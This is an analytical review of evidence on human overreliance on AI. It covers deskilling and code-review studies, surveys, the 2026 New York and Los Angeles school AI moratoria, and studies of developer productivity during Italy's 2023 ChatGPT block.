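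Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Both results could therefore be right if AI makes doctors less attentive only for as long as they keep using it. But the Norwegian trial had no comparison group that never used AI, and the less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

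Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after doctors started using it, but doctors may have improved for other reasons over that time. Overall, the evidence supports a warning about AI in colonoscopy but not the claim that AI has made these doctors permanently worse.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using records that also show how colleagues checked their work. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The study counted pull requests, the sets of code changes that developers submit for others to review.

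Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company attributed about 90% of them to AI. He et al. compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues who weren't using AI, and estimate that adopting and using the tools raised output by about half. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, so it may or may not be due to AI.

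The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise. But the way people reviewed the code changed a great deal.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A human reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An AI reviewed it | About 19% | About 84% |

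Reviewers were not doing less work, so this is not necessarily complacency. The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, so people were reviewing roughly 2.4 times as many as before (3.1 × 68 ÷ 89), while the number of developers who acted as reviewers grew only by a factor of 1.5. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

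This looks more like a shortage of time than growing trust in AI. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those marked as AI-written got about 9% more human comments after the target was set and were about as likely as others to get a human review. If reviewers had simply come to trust AI, they should have looked less closely at the AI-written changes. The theory that people weigh the time and effort of checking against its benefit explains this pattern well, because with twice as many changes to review, each careful review left less time for the rest.

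The steady share of reversals is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but somebody has to notice a fault before reversing a change, and less thorough review could let faults go unnoticed for longer. Many security flaws, outages and pieces of hard-to-maintain code also don't lead to reversals. He and colleagues estimate that the number of reversals per developer still rose by about 40% because output grew so much. Similarly, a user who starts asking an AI five times as many questions will accept more wrong answers in total even if the share they accept stays the same.

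The company was also unusually favourable to AI use because it didn't limit what developers could spend on the tools. Its experience shows that a business can greatly increase its output without an obvious rise in errors, but it doesn't show that most businesses would do the same.

### Following the same people

Panel studies question or test the same people several times, so they don't have to compare new users with a different group of experienced ones. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), 114 people rated their own dependence on AI three times over more than a year. The average score rose from 6.01 to 6.87. Most of the increase came in the second part of the study, and the earlier rise could be due to chance.

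Individual changes varied widely. Their standard deviation was about 2.2 points, more than twice the average rise, so many people's scores probably fell. The study also had no comparison group, and AI was improving and spreading throughout the period. Some people may have felt more dependent because their employers had built AI into their work.

Over the same period, people's positive and negative attitudes to AI both weakened. People may come to depend on AI much as they do on email, without admiring it or worrying about it. The questionnaire could not show whether people who felt dependent would do worse without AI.

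People may also come to think more highly of a particular chatbot as they use it. In *Tailored to you*, participants rated theirs as increasingly competent and useful over repeated sessions, whichever version they had. They also felt closer to it and told it more about themselves. Higher ratings are reasonable if the chatbot keeps giving good answers, but they become a problem if people stop checking answers they ought to check. Ratings of competence don't show whether participants stopped checking.

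### What surveys add

In 2025, Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers, people whose jobs mainly involve handling information, about times they had used generative AI. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more.

That pattern fits the idea that trust discourages checking, but people may not know how carefully they check. Someone who no longer notices errors has no reason to report a problem, and others may say they check because they think they should. People may also truthfully report less effort because the AI made the task easier, while being just as careful about the result.

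Michael Gerlich's survey of 666 people in Britain, also from 2025, linked frequent use of AI tools to lower scores for critical thinking. Cognitive offloading statistically accounted for some of the link. The survey took place at one time, so it can't show which came first, though newspapers and commentators often treat such results as proof that AI weakens the mind.

Causation could run the other way, since people who dislike hard thinking may turn to AI more often because it spares them the effort. Shaw and Nave found some support for this reverse causation, as participants who enjoyed effortful thinking opened their chatbot less often. Age, education or type of work could also affect both AI use and test scores. A statistical link between offloading and both of these measures doesn't solve the problem, because people who find reasoning difficult have a reason to offload more of it.

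In 2026, Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 299 students and found that those who trusted AI more and routinely used it more reported thinking less about their work. Previous experience with AI did not protect against this. The finding is evidence against the hope that people will become careful simply by using AI for long enough, but it does not show that experience has no effect. Some students may have learned to spot errors while others got into the habit of copying, and the two effects could cancel out in the average.

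Surveys that follow people over time can reduce the problem of reverse causation. If heavy AI use in March predicted weaker reasoning in September among students who had reasoned equally well in March, AI would be a more likely cause. But something else, such as a heavier workload, might still explain both the AI use and the decline. To rule that out, researchers would have to assign AI use at random, as they did in the learning trials.

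### Which changes are shown and which are suspected

The records show that experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer steps one by one and interrupt more often, and that people at one company reviewed a smaller share of the code as output grew. Neither change in supervision is known to have led people to accept a larger share of AI's errors. Self-rated dependence also rose in a small panel, but this may mean only that people used AI more.

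AI use may cause a lasting loss of skill among people who were already competent, but this is unproven. The Polish study makes the possibility worth taking seriously, though the Norwegian trial casts doubt on whether the loss would be large once doctors stopped using AI. It is equally uncertain whether long experience with AI protects people, because the records that suggest a protective effect leave out those who gave up on the tool.

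A better test would give the same people a few answers with known errors in their first week of using an AI, after three months and after a year. A comparison group would start using the AI later, so that researchers could separate the effect of experience from changes in the AI itself. If people accepted a larger share of the errors over time, that would be strong evidence of complacency. If the share fell even though they checked fewer answers overall, they would have learned which answers to check.

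## What a ban could and could not change: the argument on both sides

In September 2026, New York City's public schools banned student-facing AI in classes up to eighth grade (about age 14), and Los Angeles barred all its students from using generative AI on district devices for a year. New York's high-school students may still use a limited set of approved tools. Both districts have a year to write longer-term policies, as Mills Rodrigo reported in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (2026).

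The argument that such bans can't cure overreliance has five premises:

1. Overreliance lies in how a person treats an answer.
2. A ban changes only which answers people can get or publish.
3. People who want AI will move to private accounts and other tools.
4. People under a ban get no practice at checking AI's answers.
5. They also lose the benefit of its right answers.

These premises can't all be fully true at once. If everyone moves to a private account, nobody loses the AI's right answers or the practice at checking its work. If nobody does, the people the ban covers lose both, but they also avoid all the AI's wrong answers. Anyone who argues against a particular ban therefore has to estimate how many people will get around it.

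### Fewer errors without better checking

A ban can reduce the number of AI errors people accept, even if they remain just as likely to accept each wrong answer, because they see fewer AI answers. In the earlier example, a user asks 100 questions and accepts 8 of the AI's 10 wrong answers. If a ban halves the number of questions, the user accepts about 4 wrong answers, although the overreliance rate is still 80%.

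A complete ban may not leave the user better off. With the AI, this user had at most 19 wrong answers in total. Under the ban, someone who gets 60 of the 100 right alone would have 40 wrong answers. The ban would help if the chatbot were less accurate than its user, as the break-even calculation implies, or if the user turned to a better source, such as a consulate's website for visa rules.

A ban might also change people's habits. If repetition turns asking an AI into a reflex, less repetition should weaken the reflex. This is plausible, but researchers would have to test people after months without AI to find out.

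### Where the use goes

Many students say they would obey a ban. Contractor and Reyes (2025), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, asked students at Middlebury College how likely they were to use AI in a class under different rules. With no restrictions, 52.5% said they were likely to use it, compared with 13.3% under a ban. Each student rated all the rules together, which may have exaggerated the contrast. Carvajal and colleagues avoided this problem by showing each student one randomly chosen rule, and found that a ban lowered intended use by 37 percentage points among women and 21 points among men.

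If some students ignore a ban, those who obey it may fall behind, and some Middlebury students called blanket bans unfair for this reason.

Bans on AI work much better when people are supervised. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, with supervisors in the room, about 70% of the students who were allowed to use AI did so, and almost none of the others did. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) describes a programming course that used to forbid AI for unsupervised coding assignments. Software logged every time students pasted text, but not where outside text came from. Students pasted more once the course allowed AI, but they had also pasted text under the ban, and the researchers infer that a good deal of that earlier text came from AI.

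Enforcement also takes staff time. *To Police or to Guide* (2026) reports that some computer science instructors who looked for AI in students' work acknowledged how much labour it took. Many chose to prevent AI use during assessments instead.

The Los Angeles moratorium applies to district devices, so students can still use a phone or a home computer. It may therefore affect lessons much more than homework.

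### When right answers do the harm

A student who copies AI answers can miss out on practice even when the answers are right. The argument against bans doesn't address this harm because it concerns wrong answers. The harm comes from having the answer at hand, so a ban on access removes its cause, provided the student then does the work.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* uses large-scale data from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, to compare word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require an on-screen tool. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 27% among college students and 31% among high-school students. In supervised placement tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% compared with graph problems. A drop of that size would lower a 60% chance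 of a correct answer to about 53%.

The decline could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%, and the researchers inferred AI use rather than observing it. But in unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose sharply, as they would if students were getting help.

Study time fell by only 9% in middle school and showed no detectable change in fifth grade. New York's ban is therefore strictest for the pupils whose study time had changed least by 2025. Its supporters could reply that habits are easier to prevent than to break.

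An experiment in chess clubs suggests that learners find it hard to limit their own use of AI help. Over three months, Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani gave one group an AI tutor that offered tips at selected moments, while another group could also ask for help on demand. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the group with help on demand improved by 30%, and the group without it improved by 64%. INSEAD Knowledge reports that students with help on demand knew they relied on it too much, yet used it more and more. Both groups had AI, so the experiment is evidence for restricting help on demand, but it doesn't show that students would learn more without AI.

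The effect of a ban on learning also varies. The Middlebury students learned more with AI than without it, so a ban would have reduced their learning. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), a study of students learning to write mathematical proofs, found that earlier access to AI tools raised homework scores but made no significant difference to scores on the next exam, which students took without AI. A ban there would have lowered homework scores with no detectable loss of learning.

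### Practice at checking

A ban takes away practice at checking AI answers, but that practice may teach people little unless they find out which answers were wrong, and in everyday chatbot use they often don't. A teacher can provide that feedback without giving students open access to a chatbot, for example by handing out an AI-written solution with three known errors and asking the class to find them.

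Checking an AI's answer also requires knowledge of the subject. A student who hasn't learned fractions can't tell that a chatbot has added two of them wrongly. A ban during the early years of a subject might therefore make students better at checking AI later, even though they would have spent less time using it. This is a good argument for teaching the subject first, but the experiments so far haven't tested whether doing so makes students better at checking.

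### Readers who didn't choose the AI

A content ban can protect readers without making them less credulous or reducing writers' reliance on AI. Someone who reads an encyclopedia article or a court filing didn't ask a chatbot for it and may not know that one wrote it. Such readers trust the text partly because they assume a person has checked it. If an editor keeps out one unchecked paragraph, thousands of readers avoid its errors.

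A rule requiring writers to check their text would address errors more directly than a ban, and would allow accurate AI writing. But an editor can't see whether a writer checked. A ban may be easier to enforce because AI writing sometimes has visible signs, such as an invented reference.

Even so, a content ban depends heavily on writers' cooperation. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 journals and 5.2 million papers, and estimated that AI-written text grew about as fast in journals with an AI policy as in those without one. This is weak evidence about bans, because only 27 of the journals prohibited AI, while 3,556 allowed it if authors disclosed it. The study also lacked the dates when journals adopted their policies, and some policies may have been too recent to have an effect.

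They searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023, and only 76 disclosed using AI to help with the writing. A content ban that relies on writers to report themselves is likely to miss most violations.

### Commitment and delay

A ban can also serve as a commitment device, a way to help people keep to a choice they would otherwise abandon. In interviews for *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), computing students described using AI despite feeling guilty and believing it harmed their learning, and several felt powerless to stop. An outside rule could help such students do what they already want to do.

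A whole group can have the same problem. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, asked parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month AI subscription for their child. The average offer rose by more than 60% when the share of other teenagers using AI went from 20% to 80%. Some parents also read about the lower exam scores in the Turkish trial. This made them more pessimistic about AI's effects but hardly changed what they would pay. It also made them more likely to prefer a world in which no students were allowed to use AI (57%, compared with 44% of the other parents).

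These choices are consistent, because a parent may want no child to use AI and still buy it for their own child if the rest of the class has it. According to Chicago Booth, 20% of the parents who supported a ban but allowed their child to use AI gave fear of falling behind as the reason. Unlike information, a ban could relieve that pressure. But it would have to be hard to evade, because parents who suspect that other children are using AI at home would still have the same reason to buy it. Bursztyn and colleagues also point out that schools could coordinate by adopting structured AI tools together.

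A temporary ban can give districts time to write better rules, as New York and Los Angeles intend. Both had earlier blocked ChatGPT within weeks of its release, then moved towards allowing it within the following year. A pause is more useful if the district collects evidence during it. New York plans AI pilots in some schools, which could provide a comparison. However, a coalition of teachers, parents and students that supports the pause has complained that the policy lacks measures for evaluating the tools.

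### Which harms each ban could reduce

| Harm | Access ban | Content ban |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a wrong answer | Fewer accepted errors for the people it covers, if they don't use AI elsewhere | Little change for writers, who can still ask AI in private |
| Losing skill or failing to gain it | More practice for learners, and possibly for skilled workers | More practice for writers, but only if they then write the text themselves |
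| Harm to other people | Some protection for clients or readers of the people it covers | Protection for readers who would have trusted the text |

So the argument against bans is strongest when the aim is to make adults check more carefully, and much weaker when it is to make beginners practise or to keep false text away from readers.

### What happened with calculators

Teachers had a similar argument about calculators. In the early 1980s, fewer than one in five American elementary teachers regularly let students use them in mathematics lessons, although the national association of mathematics teachers had encouraged their use since 1974.

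*Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes* (Ellington, 2000) combined the results of 53 studies. Students who had calculators in both lessons and tests improved at calculation and problem solving at every grade and ability level. This is to be expected, because such a test measures the student and the calculator together.

The tests taken without calculators are more informative. On these, students who had used calculators only in lessons did better at problem solving. Paper-and-pencil skills improved among low-ability students of all ages and average high-school students, and were no better or worse among the rest. Ellington found too few studies to say whether the skills lasted.

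Hembree and Dessart had reached a similar conclusion in their 1986 meta-analysis, except that sustained calculator use seemed to hinder basic skills among average fourth graders, who are about nine or ten.

These results give good reason to doubt that a tool must destroy the skill it replaces. But they came from calculators used alongside ordinary teaching, and a chatbot can take over more of the reasoning. The Turkish trial also showed that testing students without the tool is not enough to protect the skill. The exception for fourth grade fits the idea that people most need protection from a tool while they are learning the skill it replaces.

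### Three predictions

The two sides' arguments lead to predictions that real bans can test.

If students keep using AI elsewhere, a moratorium will reduce AI use on school networks, but they will still rush through homework that a chatbot can do. Researchers could test this by comparing how long students spend on word problems and graph problems at home, before and after the ban, in districts with and without one.

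Critics of a ban predict that it will not make students better at checking AI answers. To test this, students would answer questions with the help of an AI that makes known errors, once before the ban and again a year later. If the critics are right, the share of errors students accept will fall no more than it does in districts without a ban. A larger fall would suggest that time away from AI weakens the habit of accepting its answers.

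A ban will preserve beginners' unaided skill. Students under one should do better in supervised tests without AI than similar students who had free access, especially on the kinds of problems AI can solve. If they do no better, researchers will need the homework records to tell whether the ban failed to protect practice or students kept using AI at home.

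## Bans on access: Italy, schools and workplaces

OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy on 31 March 2023, after the country's data protection authority objected that the company had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its systems. OpenAI addressed the authority's concerns and restored access on 28 April.

Italy imposed the block over privacy concerns, not overreliance, but it made a good natural experiment on access bans because it was sudden, nationwide and unrelated to how well Italians were doing their jobs. Researchers studied programmers because many of them work in public on GitHub, a website that stores code and records the time of every change.

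### Comparing Italy with its neighbours

The ban began a week before Good Friday, when people tend to work less anyway, so comparing only Italian output before and after the ban would be misleading. The researchers instead used a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how much output changed in Italy, then subtracted the change over the same days in similar countries without a ban.

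Suppose that 24% of programmers in both Italy and France post some work on a normal day. After the ban, the share falls to 23% in Italy and, because of the approaching holiday, to 21% in France. The estimated effect of the ban is then

(23 − 24) − (21 − 24) = +2 percentage points.

Italian output fell, but by less than it would have without the ban. That conclusion holds only if output in Italy and the comparison country would have followed the same trend without the ban. Researchers can't prove this, but they can check whether the two countries followed the same trend before the ban.

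### From a 50% fall to a gain for beginners

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), released three weeks after the ban began, compared over 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. It reported that the output of Italian developers fell by about 50% for two business days.

The 50% refers only to releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can download. A user had about a 2.4% chance of publishing one on a given day, and the ban lowered that by 1.2 percentage points. Because releases are so rare, the true fall could have been anywhere from about 10% to 90%. The drop appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and three broader measures of their activity showed no clear change. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought that people had probably lost time trying to get around the block.

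A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached a different conclusion. It covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at four working days before the ban and four after. Overall, the ban had no clear effect on how much people produced or how good it was, but newer and older users reacted differently.

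People who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, whom the paper counts as less experienced, did more without ChatGPT. Their chance of producing any work on a given day rose by 1.9 percentage points from an average of 23.4%, a relative increase of about 8%. Project owners also accepted more of their code. Users with older accounts produced about as much as before but closed fewer issues (reports of bugs and other tasks). Their chance of closing one on a given day fell by 0.8 percentage points from an average of 2.0%.

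Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been holding beginners back. They cite a study by Kabir and colleagues in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. If beginners had been accepting faulty code and then struggling to repair it, the ban would have helped them by reducing the harm from overreliance. But Kreitmeir and Raschky have no data on who used ChatGPT or which answers they accepted, and they acknowledge that it may simply have been a distraction.

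The result also seems to conflict with the break-even calculation, which implies that an unreliable AI most harms people who do well without it. Here, beginners did better after losing the AI, while experienced users did slightly worse. The result and the calculation could both be right if experienced programmers are much better at spotting bad code, since the calculation for experts depends on how many of the AI's errors they accept.

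Kreitmeir and Raschky tested many outcomes, so a few would look significant by chance alone. After they corrected for this, the increase in accepted code was still very clear, but the increase in the amount of work and the experienced users' losses were not statistically significant at the usual level. Longer working hours may explain some of the gain, because less experienced users spent about 16% more time active on GitHub. Kreitmeir and Raschky argue that hours don't explain it, because people were active at the same times of day as before. The same comparison for the previous week, and for the days before Easter 2022, showed no similar pattern, which supports the finding.

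### Ways round the block

Many Italians seem to have immediately looked for a way around the ban. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the ban, Google's 100-point index of searches about VPNs was 52 points higher in Italy than Kreitmeir and Raschky would have expected. The difference faded over the next three days and averaged 21 points for the week.

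They also looked at Tor, free software that hides where a user is connecting from. Over the week, about 9% more people in Italy than expected reached it through "bridges", unlisted entry points that are harder to block.

A search for a VPN doesn't show that the person installed one, and Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data on VPN use. Searches may have declined because people gave up or had found what they needed. Still, the timing makes some evasion very likely. If so, the studies probably understate the effects of losing all access.

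### A longer study with the opposite result

Four working days are too few to show how people adapt to a ban. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including the whole ban and the four weeks after it. It counted new projects, saved changes to code and proposed changes to shared projects. By this measure, Italian developers produced 6.4% less during the ban.

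| Study | Developers | Length of ban studied | All Italian developers | Less experienced Italian developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | Four working days | No clear change in output | About 8% more likely to produce something on a given day |
| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | Four weeks | 6.4% less output | 15.2% less output |

The newest quarter of developers lost the most, and they had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned. More experienced developers showed no clear change.

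Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the earlier study's short window, but that can't be the whole explanation. In their own data, the largest drop (about 8%) came in the first week of the ban, which includes the four days in the earlier study. How each study measured output may matter more. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly asked whether a user produced anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted every change, so more beginners could have been active while producing less in total. But Kreitmeir and Raschky found broadly similar results when they used counts. The studies also used different comparison countries and different cutoffs for who counted as a beginner. It is still unclear whether the ban helped or hurt beginners.

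Bonabi and colleagues also report that developers' skill acquisition fell by 8.4% during the ban, although this result could more easily be due to chance. They measured skill acquisition by counting the programming languages each developer used for the first time. Someone who had ChatGPT write a script in an unfamiliar language would count as having acquired a skill, even if they couldn't write any of it themselves. The fall may therefore mean that developers learned less, or only that they stopped publishing code they didn't understand.

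Bonabi and colleagues also found that developers reviewed and discussed one another's work 9.6% more after the ban than before it. The increase is hard to attribute to ChatGPT, because the developers had access to it in both periods. The researchers suggest that regaining access freed up time for such work, but ChatGPT had presumably been saving time before the ban too.

The two teams disagree about which other AI tools Italians could use. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the chatbots Claude and Bard remained available, while Bonabi and colleagues give later European launch dates for both. GitHub Copilot, which completes code as a programmer types, kept working. If many developers had switched to it, output should have fallen less in projects using languages that Copilot supported, but it fell by similar amounts in projects using other languages.

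Bonabi and colleagues also repeated their analysis using only the first week of the ban, assuming that few people had VPNs by then. The results barely changed. However, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that searches for VPNs jumped that same week, so this is a weak test of whether evasion affected the results.

All these studies concern the chatbots of early 2023, which made more mistakes than today's and did less of a programmer's work. A sudden block today at a company where AI writes most of the code would probably be far more disruptive than Italy's was.

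### Schools that banned, relented and banned again

Some school districts banned ChatGPT before Italy did. Los Angeles blocked it in December 2022 and New York in January 2023, and Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon did the same, according to Mills Rodrigo. By May 2023, New York's schools chancellor was ready to "embrace" ChatGPT, and by August the superintendent in Los Angeles was considering looser rules. In March 2024, Los Angeles launched its own AI platform for students, Ed, which later failed (Blume, 2026, *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*).

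New York returned to a ban after it tried and failed to adopt a permissive policy. In March 2026, the district proposed a traffic-light system that gave most student uses of AI a yellow light, leaving the decision to teachers. After parents protested, the new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that the draft had "missed the mark".

Norway banned generative AI in its primary schools in June 2026, before either American city acted, according to *New York bans AI in primary school, three months after Norway did* (Stan, 2026).

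New York's moratorium runs for the 2026–27 school year and covers nearly 600,000 children, from classes for two-year-olds up to eighth grade. That is two-thirds of the city's pupils, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Children with disabilities can keep the assistive technology they need, and pupils learning English can keep translation tools. The district is also removing or switching off AI features in 38 programs it used to allow.

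Most high-school classes can't use AI either. The exceptions are career courses and five pilot programmes for at most 50,000 students. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* lists a weekly limit for each pilot, from 15 minutes with Quill, a reading and writing tool, to 45 minutes with Playlab, in which students use and examine AI applications made for particular assignments. Every high-school student must also take two 45-minute lessons on how AI works and its risks. Samuels said the lessons would cover overreliance.

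Los Angeles adopted a simpler rule that covers more ages. *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026) reports that software now blocks all generative AI on students' laptops and tablets. The one-year moratorium covers about 378,000 students, including those in high school. It surprised parents and even school board members. When officials announced it at a meeting, parents who had come to ask for a ban rewrote their speeches on the spot to thank the district.

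### The reasons for the moratoria

New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and Chancellor Samuels gave their reasons at a press conference (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026). Their main concern was that children would miss the effort that teaches them to think. Samuels gave the example of an eighth grader learning to solve for *x* and said, "That struggle isn't a flaw in the system". They also wanted to protect children's data and their time with teachers, and Mamdani distrusted companies that profit from selling AI to schools.

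These reasons concern children failing to learn skills, which is the harm an access ban is best suited to reduce. Officials said much less about children believing wrong answers.

Mamdani said he had yet to see a study that found AI beneficial for elementary and middle-school pupils, apart from research paid for by companies that stood to profit. The withdrawal experiments tested only high-school students, university students and adults, so they don't contradict him, but they don't show harm to younger pupils either. He also compared AI to a stove, which a six-year-old is too young to use safely but a 16-year-old can learn to use. That comparison depends on whether children who start with AI at 14 use it better than those who started at eight, and no school system has had chatbots long enough for anyone to find out.

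Some parents and teachers think New York's ban is too weak. A coalition of parents, teachers and students had asked for two years without AI in any classroom. In an interview for *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* (Gould, 2026), Kelly Clancy, who leads a parents' group, called the high-school pilots a "gift" to the technology industry. Martina Meijer, a fourth-grade teacher, wants the ban to include high schools because she fears chatbots could harm teenagers' mental health.

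Other critics think schools are the best place to learn to use AI, since teachers can guide and protect students there. The head of Tech:NYC, a technology industry group, praised the city for listening to all sides but wants high-school students to have more time with career-related AI tools. Meg Leta Jones, a professor at Georgetown University, sees a good case for switching off the worst features. But she told Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, that she would rather let schools or communities decide than have one rule for a huge district. In Los Angeles, EdSource's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026) found in October that experts and students had mixed views of the restrictions.

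The pilots may matter less than either side expects. Edia, the mathematics tool, coaches students step by step and prompts them to explain their reasoning, so it resembles the Turkish trial's GPT Tutor more than an ordinary chatbot. GPT Tutor made no difference to exam scores, although students used it for far longer than the 20 minutes a week that New York allows. Mamdani said none of the pilot programs are chatbots, but Gould reports that some include chatbots to help with reading, mathematics and grammar.

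### Phones, home computers and search summaries

None of these bans ends students' access to AI. Ross (2026) points out in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean* that students in both cities can still use chatbots on their own devices and accounts.

| Ban | What it blocks | What people can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, April 2023 | ChatGPT for users in Italy | GitHub Copilot, and ChatGPT through a VPN |
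| New York, January 2023 | ChatGPT on school devices and networks | ChatGPT on a phone or home computer |
| New York, 2026–27 | AI tools for pupils up to eighth grade, and for most high-school classes | Any AI at home, and approved tools in the high-school pilots |
| Los Angeles, 2026–27 | Generative AI on district laptops and tablets | Any AI on a student's own device |

At New York's announcement, a reporter said that students were using AI at home to cheat and asked how the city would help teachers. Samuels replied that the policy aimed to limit use in schools, and that the district would support teachers and talk to parents about use at home. Education officials treat undisclosed AI use like plagiarism, with penalties from a meeting with parents to suspension. Teachers told Gould's newsroom that such use is widespread but hard to prove. Samuels promised clearer "detection mechanisms",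 which depend on how well anyone can recognise AI-written text.

The problem is older than ChatGPT. State Senator Jabari Brisport, a former middle-school mathematics teacher, recalled an app from the late 2010s called Photomath. Students photographed a problem, and the app showed them the answer and every step. Teachers had no guidance on how to respond.

AI is hard to avoid even on school computers. Google now puts an AI summary above its search results by default. Los Angeles has told students not to interact with it, but Klein notes that they will find it hard to "unsee" the answer. The experiments with film questions suggest that she is right to worry, because people who saw AI answers they hadn't asked for almost stopped saying "I don't know". Those people were free to use the answers, so telling students to ignore the summary might help, but children would have to resist something that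 adults found very persuasive.

Companies also keep adding AI to software that schools already own. Samuels acknowledged that New York's classrooms may have more AI tools than the 38 programs the district identified, and said suppliers must tell schools when an update adds one. Victor Lee, a Stanford professor who studies AI in education, expects odd borderline cases because generative AI now does some jobs that older software did, such as suggesting the next word in an email. Clancy calls this a "lazy argument" for giving up on a ban, and expects restrictions to push companies to remove the worst features from their products.

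### Whether the moratoria can be evaluated

A panel of students, teachers, parents, officials and experts will assess New York's policy and publish recommendations in April 2027, before the moratorium ends. City officials have admitted having little hard data on how much AI schools were using before the ban, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026), so the panel will have trouble measuring how much the ban has reduced use.

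Other changes began at the same time. New York ended individual screen time up to second grade and recommended daily limits of 30 to 45 minutes for older children through eighth grade. Los Angeles had passed screen-time limits earlier in the summer. If test scores improve this year, the reason may be less time on tablets rather than less AI.

Comparing age groups won't solve this, because most of New York's high-school classes can't use AI either. The pilots are a poor comparison too, since schools must apply to join and officials choose among them. Schools that apply may have more enthusiastic teachers or better equipment. If more schools apply than the district can accept, it could choose by lottery, so that schools with the tools and those without would differ mainly by chance.

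It would be more promising to compare New York and Los Angeles with other cities. Most American districts haven't banned AI, so researchers could use the method applied in Italy to compare changes in results. Districts that introduced similar screen-time limits without banning AI would make an even better comparison.

### Bans at work

An employer that forbids AI can block it on company computers but not on an employee's phone. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many companies prohibit VPNs and Tor on their equipment, so Italians who got around the national ban probably did so mainly on their own devices and home networks. A company's ban is easier to evade than Italy's was, because an employee in a country that allows ChatGPT can use it on a personal phone without a VPN.

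For the same reason, unapproved use at work is hard to count. Company network logs don't record what happens on a private phone, and surveys rely on employees admitting they broke a rule, so both probably undercount unapproved use.

Secret use could also make overreliance more harmful. Colleagues who know that an AI drafted a report can check its figures with that in mind, but an employee who used AI despite a ban has a reason to hide it. A ban that half the staff ignore could therefore reduce the number of AI errors in a company's work while making the remaining ones harder to catch. This depends on how carefully colleagues check work they know came from AI. At the software company that doubled its output, people reviewed a smaller share of the code as the amount of code grew.

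New York's school system, as an employer, also restricts how its teachers use AI. They may use approved tools to plan lessons and do administrative tasks, but not to grade work, monitor behaviour or decide which students move up a year. Blocking software can't enforce this rule because it restricts tasks rather than tools. A teacher could paste essays into a tool approved for lesson planning and ask for marks. Doing the same at home on a private account would leave no trace on the district's systems.

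Mamdani said the city trusts its staff to comply with the new policy. Some teachers had been trying out AI with their students before it existed. Michael Mulgrew, president of the teachers' union, objects that individual teachers shouldn't have to work out which programs break the rules, and says the city should start with the source. He has a point, because a teacher can now break the ban by opening a familiar program that has just added an AI feature.

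### The three predictions so far

The best supported of the three predictions about bans is that people will keep using AI elsewhere. Italians searched for VPNs as soon as the block began, and students in the programming course that used to forbid AI had apparently been pasting in AI-written code all along. But if either study of developers is right that the block affected their work, evasion in Italy was only partial. Teenagers could evade the school moratoria more often, because picking up a phone after school takes less effort than getting round a national block. This may not be true of seven-year-olds, who depend on their parents for devices.

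The prediction that a ban won't make people better at checking AI answers has not been tested. Neither Italian study recorded which wrong answers developers accepted before or after the ban. Beginners may have submitted better code while ChatGPT was unavailable, but possibly only because they saw fewer wrong answers. The gain also shrank within days. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners may have gone back to ChatGPT because it was easier than learning to code without it. A ban that ended so soon is unlikely to produce a lasting improvement in checking.

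Supporters of bans predict that beginners will keep or gain more unaided skill. One study of Italy's ban found that newer developers did better without ChatGPT and another found that they did worse, but neither tested their unaided skill. The ban also lasted only four weeks, which was too short for most of them to learn much that ChatGPT had been doing for them. New York's moratorium should be a better test, since it lasts a school year and covers the ages at which children learn to read, write and do arithmetic.

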